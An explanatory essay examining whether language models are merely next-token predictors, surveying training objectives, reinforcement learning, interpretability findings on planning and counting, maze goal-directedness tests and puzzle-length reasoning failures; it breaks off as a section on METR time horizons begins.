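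Lowering the error rate also helps. By LeCun's formula, an agent has an even chance of getting through about 70 steps when the error rate e is 1%, and about 700 when it is 0.1%. The length of task that agents complete half the time has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, according to a measurement cited by Wang and colleagues. That trend would fit the formula if the error rate kept halving, but then the formula sets no fixed limit on how long a predictor can keep working.

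### Does the model act, or the system around it?

Someone could grant all of this and still insist that the language model doesn't act. The model returns probabilities, and the larger system of model, harness and tools takes the actions.

This is correct as a description. Without the harness, the model's text changes nothing, and without its tools GeneGPT could hardly have matched DNA to a genome. LeCun draws a similar line in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with the technologist James Manyika, where he says that a "pure LLM" does no search. He knows of systems in which a language model proposes many answers and a second network rates them and picks the best, but he says these are no longer pure LLMs. That is a reasonable way to use the term, and it means these systems aren't counterexamples to his claim. But the claim then doesn't apply to a product that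 contains anything more than the language model.

The original argument concludes that the system cannot act on its own because it only predicts. Replying that the larger system does the acting keeps the premise that the model only predicts, but concedes that a system acts. This gives up the conclusion, which was what made the argument interesting. The shop's developer gave her bug to the whole agent, and the whole agent edited her code.

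A critic could still say that anything resembling choice in the larger system comes from the harness, which people wrote. GeneGPT is a good test of this claim because its harness is only fifteen lines long and contains no information about genes. The harness can recognise an arrow and a blank line and fetch a web page. The network's output tokens determine which page to fetch, what to look up after reading it and when to stop. The network's quality also matters. *Nano Bio-Agents (NBA)* (2025) reports that GeneGPT's method performed worse with smaller models because they wrote incorrect web addresses or misunderstood the page that came back.

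A chess player who phones her moves to a friend at the board is still the one choosing them, even though the friend moves the pieces. Similarly, a network may choose actions that something else carries out. Critics may object that the player understands chess and the network understands nothing. That may be true, but the objection is about understanding, and it would apply equally if the network moved the pieces itself.

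Lin thinks the loop "can function as a decision-making controller" even though each call to the model is still next-token prediction. But he also holds that these systems have no unified beliefs or intentions and no human-like understanding, and he wants to distinguish competence at tasks from agency.

The distinction between model and system matters most for responsibility, because people choose the tools and permissions that turn a predictor into something that acts. Lin mentions *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline liable for false information from its chatbot and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot could itself be responsible. The ruling is compatible with saying that the deployed system acted. A company that gives an agent the password to its database is responsible for what the agent deletes, just as the bank is responsible for the payments its filter blocks.

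## Are current models still only next-token predictors?

An agent can act even if the network inside it only predicts. But developers now train these networks for prediction and for a second, quite different goal.

### Two training goals

In pretraining, developers try to make a number called the loss as small as possible. For a text of T tokens, the loss is

L = −(1/T) × [log P(w₁) + log P(w₂ | w₁) + … + log P(w_T | w₁, …, w_T₋₁)]

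Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains pre-training loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The loss on "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives that token after "I really like". If the probability is 0.2, the loss is 1.61, and at 0.5 it is 0.69. The overall loss is the average over all tokens. The right answer at every position is the token that comes next in the text, whether or not the text is true. Learning to predict a false sentence that people write often therefore lowers the loss more than learning to predict a true one that they rarely write.

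In reinforcement learning, the model gets a prompt x and writes a whole output y, and a scorer gives that output a reward R(y). The goal is to make the expected reward as large as possible:

J = Σ P(y | x) × R(y)

The formula sums over all possible outputs and contains no text to match. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (Kempt and Lavie, 2026) describes two common sources of reward: a second model trained on people's rankings of outputs, and a program that checks the work, for example by comparing the answer to a maths problem with the known solution. If the program checks only the final answer, nothing specifies what the thousands of tokens of working before it should be.

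Fine-tuning on instructions paired with good responses uses the same loss as pretraining but on different text, so a critic can fairly call it imitation.

A toy case brings out the difference. Suppose a maths question has a popular wrong answer, which nine out of ten people who write about it online give. A model that predicts these people perfectly gives the correct answer a probability of 0.10, and any other number would raise its loss. The model works out the probabilities from a score for each answer:

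P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(wrong score − correct score))

A probability of 0.10 means that the wrong answer's score is 2.20 higher.

Now suppose a program gives a reward of 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the wrong one. The expected reward is then just P, the probability of the correct answer. A policy-gradient step changes each score in proportion to how much the change would raise the expected reward. For the correct answer's score that slope is P × (1 − P) = 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09, and for the wrong answer's score it is −0.09. With a step size of 10, the correct answer's score goes up by 0.9 and the wrong answer's goes down by 0.9. The gap shrinks from 2.20 to 0.40, and P rises from 0.10 to about 0.40. A second step of the same size takes it to about 0.99. (Real training programs can't compute the slope exactly, so they estimate it by having the model write many outputs and scoring them.)

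The model copied no example in either step. It also got worse at predicting what people write about this question, with its average loss rising from 0.33 to 0.55 after the first step and to about 4 after the second. The 0.99 probability is no longer a sensible estimate of what anybody will write. One could still call it a prediction of the model's own output, but only in the sense that a loaded die's probabilities predict its rolls.

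The toy case also gives the critics some support, because the slope P × (1 − P) is close to zero when P is tiny. If pretraining had left the correct answer with a probability of one in a million, the same step would have changed almost nothing, and a program that sampled a few thousand outputs would probably never have found a correct one to reward. Reinforcement learning strengthens outputs that the predictor already produces some of the time. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) similarly reports that the rate at which real models improve under reinforcement learning depends largely on how much data they saw in pretraining, and only weakly on their size.

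### A base model and a poetry request

Kelsey Piper, a columnist at The Argument, used GPT-2 to show readers how a model behaves with only pretraining. When she asked who was president in 1880 and added "answer in iambic pentameter", GPT-2 continued the text as if it came from a history book. When she told it to say something racist, it neither complied nor refused, but continued the sentence as somebody's opinion about how people use the word. Claude answered the poetry request with verse about Rutherford B. Hayes and, when she asked for a critique, said that "Rutherford" spoils the metre. Piper concludes that building a next-token predictor is only the first step, and that almost all the intelligent behaviour people see in AI comes from the work done afterwards.

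The demonstration changes both the strength of the model and whether it had further training. GPT-2 is from 2019, and Piper herself says it is a very weak text predictor. Much larger models with no further training can do a good deal with the right prompt. Yao and colleagues left PaLM's parameters unchanged, and it did household chores in a text game after seeing one or two worked examples. GPT-2's odd replies therefore show that a base model (a model fresh from pretraining) has no particular tendency to treat a question as a request, not that a predictor is unable to answer questions. A base model answers when an answer is the likely continuation of the text so far, and in much of what people write, a question is followed by something else.

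Another of Piper's examples is weaker. She points out that a current model will, on request, write grammatical text that is very surprising in its context, and asks how something that can only produce the most likely token could also produce the least likely. But after a request for surprising text, surprising text is the likely continuation. Piper partly concedes this when she adds that the two tasks are, in a sense, very similar.

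One of her readers replied below the column that Harper had been right. The reader argued that language models are next-token predictors at every stage of production. The reader added that fine-tuning shifts the distribution of the predictions, that the hidden part of the prompt shifts it more, and that almost all the model's information was already in the base model.

The reader is right that a tuned model still returns a probability for every token and that tuning shifts those probabilities. Calling this a shift makes it sound small, but the description fits a change of any size. In the toy case, the shift raised the probability of the correct answer from 0.10 to 0.99. If a system writes its chess moves as text, going from a beginner's moves to a grandmaster's is also a shift in a distribution over tokens.

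The reader is probably also right about where a model's information comes from. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* considers an agent that writes more than a million tokens during a long task and then learns only whether it passed or failed. That result carries at most one bit of information, so the agent gets less than one bit per million tokens it writes, roughly a millionth of what pretraining offers. Most of what a model knows therefore very likely comes from pretraining.

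The later stages of training may still matter a lot to what the model does. A pilot needs thousands of hours to learn to fly, but a few words from air traffic control can change where she lands. GPT-2's failure to answer a question is mostly a matter of direction rather than skill, so it might take little information to correct. But Piper can't infer from the change in behaviour that the abilities are new.

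### Which stage do the abilities come from?

Piper credits almost everything to the later stages, while her reader credits almost everything to the base model. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues for something close to the reader's view in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He writes that the many other methods in modern AI are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. OpenAI published the argument in November 2026 together with the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5.

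Much of that record fits Piper's view better. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the loss hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. He concludes that, except for the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 was almost entirely in post-training, meaning everything after pretraining. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* goes further and says that the GPT-5 series and the early reasoning models o1 and o3, which write out long working before they answer, were all built on one base model, GPT-4o. If so, post-training alone produced 18 months of gains.

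*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3. Their pretraining losses were roughly the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 for capability and o3 scored 149. Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), adds scores of 142.5 for o1 and 137 for GPT-4.5 from the same comparison, which it describes as Anthropic's internal rating of overall capability. GPT-4.5 scored lower than o3 even though it had a lower loss, which means it was better at predicting the next token.

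The GPT-4.5 result counts against the view that a model's abilities are just its skill at prediction, because the better predictor of the two was the less capable system. But the comparison isn't a controlled experiment. Reasoning models also use far more computation on each answer, which must explain some of the gap, even if reinforcement learning taught them to use that computation well.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responds to Pachocki's proposal that AI companies use pretraining loss to agree on limits. He objects that this loss doesn't depend at all on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as assistants.

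Since early 2026, however, prediction has been improving quickly again. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. This means that the probability a model typically gives to the right token used to grow by about 2% a year and now grows by about 17%. OpenAI measured the loss on a small set of code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts that it is.

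Neither "almost all" claim holds up. Raschka more plausibly says that pretraining gives a model its knowledge, post-training lets it get at that knowledge, and the harness lets it apply it. But the stages are less separable than even this suggests. In the toy case, one reward step raised the probability of the correct answer from 0.10 to 0.40. It could add that 0.30 only because prediction had already put the answer at 0.10, and there is no good way to divide the final 0.40 between the two stages.

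### How much of the training is reinforcement learning?

Developers seldom publish how they divide computing among the stages of training. The best measurement is in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), which adds up the computing used for one full set of language models. Reinforcement learning took about 1.4 million GPU hours (a GPU is the type of chip that does most AI computing), or 17% of the total, leaving out some data that the developers generated in advance. For the reasoning versions, it used the most computing of any stage after pretraining. Most of that computing went to running the model to produce outputs for scoring, so at this stage the model learned largely from its own writing. The paper predicts that reinforcement learning's share will grow, because reasoning models write at length and agents must produce long sequences of actions.

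Other figures are patchier. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning cost $2.6 million for the larger of two models and $0.9 million for the smaller, with thousands of GPUs on a single run. The tasks came from many environments and harnesses, so these models were trained inside agent loops before release. Anthropic has thousands of such training environments, according to 凤凰网科技. The highest share comes from a marketing blog, Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), which relays a disclosure by the company Cursor that its coding model Composer 1.5 took more computing for reinforcement learning than for pretraining the base model. The blog also claims that this is now true of the leading labs in general, but one specialised model is weak evidence for that.

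There is some reason to expect reinforcement learning's share of the training budget to rise with scale. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* fits a formula to training runs and uses it to simulate 400 ways of dividing each budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The best split gives reinforcement learning a larger share as the budget grows, though this result depends on the formula's accuracy. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of AI capabilities began to climb almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning arrived. Plenty else changed in those years, and such coincidences are easy to find after the fact, but the timing agrees with what OpenAI's loss figures suggest.

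Current leading models are therefore not trained only to predict the next token. Prediction may well account for most of the computing used to train many of them, but this seems to be false of at least one.

### What shaped the system and how it works

The blogger Scott Alexander read the replies to Piper and thought that arguing about later training stages missed something. Suppose the critics were right that everything else is an extra layer on a next-token predictor. His essay of February 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, argues that the phrase would still describe only what shaped the system, and not how the system works. He sets people and language models side by side at several levels:

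| Level | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| What designs the learner | Evolution, which favours survival and reproduction | Companies, which want profit |
| What learning improves | Prediction of the next sensation | Prediction of the next token |
| What learning builds | Knowledge of the world and ways of thinking | Probably also some model of the world |
| What that runs on | Nerve cells in patterns nobody fully understands | Numbers in patterns nobody fully understands |

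A woman doing a sum may be carrying the one. She isn't thinking about reproduction, though evolution shaped her brain for it, or guessing her teacher's next word, though she may have learned to add partly by doing so. Alexander thinks that a model doing a sum likewise need not be working out which tokens tend to appear near "three". On his account, critics who say it must be are confusing how the model learned with what it does when it adds.

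Alexander's comparison with evolution resembles the "next-child producers" of Hussain and colleagues. He admits that his version is "slightly off", because evolution's counterpart is the company and not the training on tokens. He doesn't discuss a further difference, which is that a base model doing algebra is giving probabilities for the next token, exactly what training rewarded, while a woman doing algebra is not having children at that moment. "It is really just predicting" is therefore literally true of each step the model takes, unlike "she is really just reproducing" when said of the woman.

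Like the version from Hussain and colleagues, the comparison with evolution shows that a simple goal doesn't guarantee a simple mechanism, but it doesn't rule one out. Evolution selected moths and mathematicians by the same standard, and a moth circling a lamp is following a fairly crude rule. Similarly, a table of how often each word follows another can have exactly the same goal as a large language model, the lowest possible loss, but it contains only counts. The comparison therefore gives no reason to reject a critic's claim that Claude is an enormous and very refined version of that table.

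Alexander also compares next-token training to predictive coding, a theory in neuroscience that the brain constantly predicts what the senses will report and adjusts itself when the prediction is wrong. He calls the match very close, though not exact. If people also learn by prediction, then being a predictor can't be what separates machines from them.

A commenter at Astral Codex Ten objects that most versions of predictive coding don't present it as the only way human thought works. The commenter says it may be common in the parts of the brain that handle the senses, but nobody in the field equates people with predictive-coding machines. This seems a fair objection to relying heavily on the theory. Even if the theory is entirely right, people and models differ in how they learn. A baby who drops a spoon changes what she will see and hear next, and learns from that, whereas a model's predictions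 during pretraining don't change the text it is trained on. People also keep learning all day, while a deployed model's parameters normally stay fixed. Reinforcement learning and the agent loop supply some of the missing interaction, but in that case they make the model more like the baby, rather than next-token prediction doing so.

Alexander's point that a goal is not a mechanism would still stand if neuroscientists abandoned predictive coding as a theory of the brain. He would lose only the retort that people are in the same position.

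The training goal still matters, although his argument tempts people to think it hardly does. Another commenter suggests thinking of a language model as writing text that might plausibly have occurred in its training data. The commenter holds that, for questions about court cases, links and citations, this description still predicts the output better than assuming the model is answering truthfully. One would expect a system that learned what citations look like to invent court cases with convincing names. Piper recommends the opposite rule of thumb, which is to expect Claude to do what a very smart and motivated person would do on almost any computer task. Her rule can help predict whether the game mod will work, and the commenter's can help predict whether a cited source exists. Training that rewards correct answers should make the commenter's rule less useful over time, at least where a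 program can check the answer.

### Three claims in one phrase

Critics who call a current model "just a next-token predictor" may mean that its output has the form of a prediction. That is true of GPT-2 and every tuned model since, but it explains little about how any of them works.

They may mean that developers trained it to predict. This is true of base models and of fine-tuning on examples, but not of reinforcement learning. However, how a model was trained may matter less than either side assumes. A third commenter at Astral Codex Ten points out that reinforcement learning alone could in principle produce exactly the same parameters, although nobody could do this in practice. The two models would respond identically to every prompt. If we judge a system by what it does and how it does it, either both models make decisions or neither does. This counts against critics who rest their case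 on pretraining, and equally against anyone who thinks a model starts to decide things because its developers switched to rewards.

Or they may mean that prediction is all that happens inside the model. The argument against AI agency depends on this claim, but neither the form of the output nor the goal of the training can establish it. The claim is also hard to define, because prediction can involve other operations, such as counting and comparing. Alexander mentions research at Anthropic which found that Claude predicts where a line of text will break by tracking the line's length and comparing it with the space available. A claim that models don't plan is easier to test, because researchers can examine a network's internal activity, alter it, and see whether the later words change.

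## Do models plan and pursue goals, or only match patterns?

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, and found that it plans ahead when writing rhyming couplets. A model outputs one token after another, so it could pick each word with no idea how the line will end. Anthropic's researchers had guessed that Claude wrote its rhymes this way.

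Researchers looked inside a language model for features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to a concept, such as rabbits or words that rhyme with "it". Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line.

Such activity could be a by-product with no effect on the writing, so the researchers altered it. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the line ended in "habit". When they suppressed the rhyming feature instead, it ended in "jaguar", according to Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*. They then turned on the feature for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. It also changed the rest of the line to fit, so a poem that had ended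 on "the peaceful night" now ended "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In the rabbit poem, altering the features had an effect only when the researchers did it at the line break.

So a word that is not yet in the text can influence the words before it, which is a fair minimum definition of planning. Critics who reply that the model has only learned what sort of line tends to lead up to "rabbit" can no longer claim that its processing never extends past the next token.

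The finding is narrow, though. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are the ones where it worked. The plan also covers only a single line of verse, so it is weak evidence about whether a model can plan a week's work.

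### Counting and adding

The line-break study that Alexander mentions is *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025). It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku handles text with a fixed line width, as in old emails. To predict where a line will end, the model has to count the characters so far, compare the count with the width, and check whether the next word will fit. It receives tokens as numbers that don't show how long a word is, yet by the third line it puts the breaks in the right places, for widths from 15 to 150 characters.

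Gurnee and colleagues found the part of the model's internal activity that carries the running count. Deleting it made predictions much worse where a line break came next and had little effect elsewhere. Overwriting the count with a different number changed whether the model ended the line. A table of which word follows which has no such counter, so this is evidence against the view that Claude is an enormous version of that table. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar looked for similar counters in three smaller models. They found them where single tokens give the quantity, but found messier structures where the model has to combine information from different places in the text.

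Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates that the sum is near 92, while another looks up that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, its output described the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the 1. A model's description of its own reasoning is therefore poor evidence for either side.

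The memorised table of last digits is a clear case of pattern-matching. But the feature for adding 6 and 9 is also active when the model predicts the year in an academic citation, if the journal's volume number ends in 6 and its first volume appeared in a year ending in 0. The year is then the volume number plus a year ending in 9. The model has to detect that the citation requires a sum before it can use the memorised fact. At this level of detail, the model calculates by matching patterns, so the two are not alternatives.

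### Heading for a goal

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, pursues goals. They put it in mazes drawn as text, where it could see the whole maze and moved one square at a time towards a goal square. In the smallest mazes, 97% of its moves were on a shortest route, compared with 79% in the largest. It made no wrong moves when there were no walls, but a third of its moves were wrong in the densest mazes.

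The researchers then rotated and mirrored the mazes and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to the agent's performance. An agent that relied on remembered layouts, or tended to go right and down, would have done worse. The researchers also put a locked door in the way, and the agent fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run.

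When Arghal and colleagues removed the door but left the key, the agent still picked up the now useless key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards it. In mazes with two equally short routes, it took the route with a useless key 67% of the time. They suspect that the model has learned from games to associate keys with progress. If so, a learned association worked against the goal in the prompt, and the same runs contain evidence for both sides of the argument. The effect was usually weak, since the agent reached the goal in 99% of the runs with the useless key and no door.

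The researchers also trained small networks to read the agent's internal activity. These usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions. They predicted the agent's next move correctly 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and its next five moves in the right order 7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. So the activity contains some trace of a plan, but the trace weakens quickly for later moves.

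On average, 58% of the agent's wrong moves would have been right if the maze had been as the decoded map showed it. Arghal and colleagues take this to mean that many errors come from a blurred map rather than the lack of a goal. That may be so, but an agent has only four moves to choose from and often two of them are equally good, so many of these matches could be luck. Altering the internal activity also changed the agent's moves only when the researchers altered every layer of the network at once. The case that this agent pursues a goal therefore rests mostly on its behaviour. (Philosophers disagree about whether behaviour is enough.)

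The goal came from the prompt, so this is evidence that the model chose the means, not that it has goals of its own. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) let GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and other models select their own goals and found that they chose differently from people.

### Competing answers

An agent also needs some view of how things are. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) defines a belief as an internal representation of a concept that forms in response to the input and influences what the model writes next. The researchers gave two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B, factual questions, each with a false answer. For example, they might tell a model that, according to an encyclopaedia, the capital of France is New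 York, and then ask it for the capital of France.

While the model reasoned, the researchers measured how strongly its internal activity represented each answer. Their score is positive when the true answer is stronger and negative when the false one is. For Gemma it was 0.45 with no false answer in the prompt, and 0.34 when the prompt mentioned the false answer neutrally ("New York is a city"). It fell to −0.22 when the prompt attributed the false claim to an anonymous Reddit post, and to −0.40 when it cited an encyclopaedia. The neutral mention had little effect, so the mere presence of the words can't explain the negative scores.

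To test whether these representations affect the answer, the researchers amplified the one the model had not chosen. In 67% to 85% of cases, depending on the model and the task, this moved the scores of the two answers in the intended direction, which would happen half the time by chance. A shift counted even if the model's answer stayed the same. Both models could also, to some extent, report how strong their own representations were. Gemma sorted them into low, medium and high with 39% to 48% accuracy, where chance is 33%. Llama did better than that on factual questions but was barely above chance on a second task about pronouns.

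"Agency" in this study means choosing one of two answers, which is much less than the word suggests. The study adds evidence that the choice depends on something inside the model that responds to the credibility of a source.

### Languages that nobody has written in

A critic could reply that all these tasks resemble something in the training data, since the internet is full of couplets and mazes. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) addresses this objection by testing models on invented rules that require text almost nobody would write. The researchers described the rules in English, gave no examples of correct output, and ran each task 50 times on GPT-4o, OLMo, a Llama base model, and Qwen with and without written reasoning.

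One prompt listed pairs of letters that rarely occur together in English, described them as the parts of a new language, and asked for a story in that language. Another prompt included the same list but asked for a story in ordinary English. A model that only echoes its prompt would use the rare pairs about equally in both stories. In GPT-4o's stories, the rare pairs made up 57% of all letter pairs with the first prompt and 0.2% with the second. The Llama base model's stories did not reliably differ between the two prompts.

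In a harder task, the models translated between two invented languages in which the same ending might mark the present tense in one and the past tense in the other. All the models came closer to the right answer than random strings did. The researchers then replaced the letters with numbers and punctuation. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Qwen with reasoning scored 0.65 in the median run, GPT-4o scored 0.06, and OLMo and Llama scored 0. Qwen occasionally got the answer exactly right.

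Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that the tendency of certain symbols to occur together can't explain what the models do. They grant that everything in their paper is pattern-matching if "pattern" includes patterns at any level of abstraction. A critic can accept that definition, but pattern-matching then includes working out a new grammar from a description of it, so the critic can no longer infer that a system which matches patterns can't work out what to do in an unfamiliar situation.

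However, most of the models did very badly on the number version, even though it required much the same kind of translation as the letter version. Critics have been collecting results like this for years.

### When the wording changes

*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) lists several of the older failures, for example that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn that B is A. The best-known study of such failures is probably *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), which changed the numbers in grade-school maths problems or added a clause that didn't affect the answer, such as a remark that five of the apples being counted are rather small. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) still relies on tests of this kind and reports that they cause large drops in leading models' accuracy.

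Changing the numbers is a better test than adding an irrelevant detail. Nearly every detail in a school problem matters, so a solver who tries to use the small apples is following a sensible rule for such problems, and many pupils would do the same. But if a model gets a problem right with 17 apples and wrong with 23, it was probably relying on having seen the original, unless the new numbers also make the arithmetic harder.

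More recent tests of rewording have found smaller effects. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reworded test questions to refer to things indirectly, and the average accuracy of six models fell from 61.5% to 54.5%. Qwen3-235B, which had the best score on the original questions (83%), lost almost 15 points, while GPT-4o lost none. So some of the models' accuracy came from familiar wording, but most of it remained after the questions were reworded.

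*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) tested Gemini 3.0 Pro on problems about rearranging stacks of blocks, then on disguised versions of them. The model's performance stayed high, and the length of its reasoning grew in proportion to the number of steps in the problem, as one would expect if it was working through the steps in order.

### When the puzzle gets longer

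The most famous sceptical result concerns the length of solutions. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, tested reasoning models on four puzzles that could be made steadily harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

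In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks and failed almost completely with eight or more. The other reasoning models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, also collapsed at some level of difficulty in every puzzle. As the puzzles approached that level, the models wrote less reasoning, though they were far from their length limit. Putting the solution method in the prompt did not help. In another puzzle, River Crossing, Claude failed on a version that takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web has few examples of this puzzle, and a critic would expect a pattern-matcher to fail where examples are rare.

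*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, raised two widely repeated objections. The first was that Apple had marked models wrong for failing to solve River Crossing with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three, which is impossible. This is correct, though the 11-move version does have a solution. The second was that models cut long lists of moves short. When Lawsen instead asked several models for a program that solves Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, they nearly always got it right, although he ran few trials.

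That second objection is weaker. At Lawsen's own estimate of ten tokens a move, solving eight disks takes about 2,550 tokens, and Claude had 64,000. The standard program for the Tower of Hanoi is also in many textbooks, so a pattern-matcher should be able to reproduce it easily.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, ran both puzzles again with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used only solvable versions of River Crossing and found that the model could get 100 pairs across with a boat for four. It struggled with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. In the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time to rule out answer length as the cause of failure, but the model still failed at around eight disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025)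 reports a similar limit for Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3.1.

The strongest 2026 result of this kind is in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026), which tested newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles. Accuracy was again high on easy versions and then fell suddenly, often by more than 50%. Improvement on one family of puzzles did not carry over to others, and longer reasoning did not reliably help. The paper argues that a system that really follows a procedure should get worse gradually, while one that relies on pattern-matching should fail suddenly.

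That test doesn't separate the two, at least in the Tower of Hanoi. Suppose a solver knows the right method and merely slips now and then, with the same small chance at every move. LeCun's formula then gives its chance of finishing without an error:

| Disks | Moves | 1 slip in 100 moves | 1 slip in 1,000 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
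| 12 | 4,095 | Practically none | 2% |

Each added disk doubles the number of moves, so even if a solver slips at a constant rate per move, its success rate collapses within a few disks. Slips would also explain why the models Apple tested did no better when the prompt contained the method, since knowing the method doesn't prevent them. But a constant slip rate doesn't explain why Claude 3.7 made its first error sooner on the larger puzzle, before move 50 with twelve disks and after move 100 with ten.

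If slips are most of the problem, catching them should help a great deal. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system of language models that solved the twenty-disk version of the puzzle, which takes over a million moves, without an error.

*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) changed the laws of nature instead of the length, giving models problems set in invented worlds. Claude Opus 4.7 passed three of its five trials, GPT-5.5 passed two and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed one. Fifteen trials are too few to rank the models, but each passed at least once and failed at least twice, so they can evidently do the task, though not reliably.

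### How one system can do both

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku used a shortcut and a chain of reasoning at the same time when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. One pathway went from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and another linked Dallas to Austin more directly. To check that the first pathway affected the answer, the researchers replaced the model's representation of Texas with that of California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

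A model built like this will perform differently from one test to the next. On a familiar question, both pathways lead to the same answer, and the model responds quickly and correctly. If a researcher changes the wording, the shortcut may produce nothing or something false, and the model is then right only if the longer pathway has a strong enough effect on the output. The maze agent's trouble with keys seems to have a similar cause, though nobody has traced it inside the network. Fragile performance is therefore evidence that a model uses shortcuts, but not that it uses only shortcuts.

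*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that people and language models both handle everyday questions about causes mainly by matching patterns, because this suits the problems they usually meet. The best models in the study did better than the people. If this account is right, being a pattern-matcher can't disqualify a system from acting on its own, because it would also disqualify most people most of the time.

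### Reasoning badly and acting

Even if every sceptical result held for every model, the results would be about reasoning, and a bad reasoner can still act, just as a bad driver can still drive. The tests also set a high standard. Utsho and colleagues count an attempt as correct only if every step is valid and the last one reaches the goal, and few people could write out 255 moves of the Tower of Hanoi without a mistake if they couldn't touch the disks. Good reasoning isn't enough for acting either, since a model can solve a puzzle perfectly in a chat window without changing anything outside it.

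Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, argue on conceptual grounds that models only appear to reason. Someone who comes home to a wet lawn may guess that it rained and then check whether the street is wet too. In their view, a language model produces the guess because its training text is full of such guesses, but never checks it against reality. They accept that other systems can help a model check its guesses, and say this "only proves the point". That holds for the bare model, but Shanahan's distinction applies here too, because a coding agent gets this kind of help whenever it runs its tests.

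Checking does not fix every failure. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had two copies of Gemini work on the Tower of Hanoi together, with a shared record of the moves, they did worse than one copy alone. They rarely broke the rules, but they often moved disks back and forth endlessly. An agent that gets stuck in such a loop while working on a company's files is reasoning badly, but it is still changing the files.

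## How much can AI agents finish without a person stepping in?

METR tests AI agents on tasks that software developers and researchers might get at work, rather than on puzzles like the Tower of Hanoi. It reports each agent's time horizon, which is the length of task the agent completes without help half the time. A task's length is how long it takes a skilled person.

### Timing people, then testing agents

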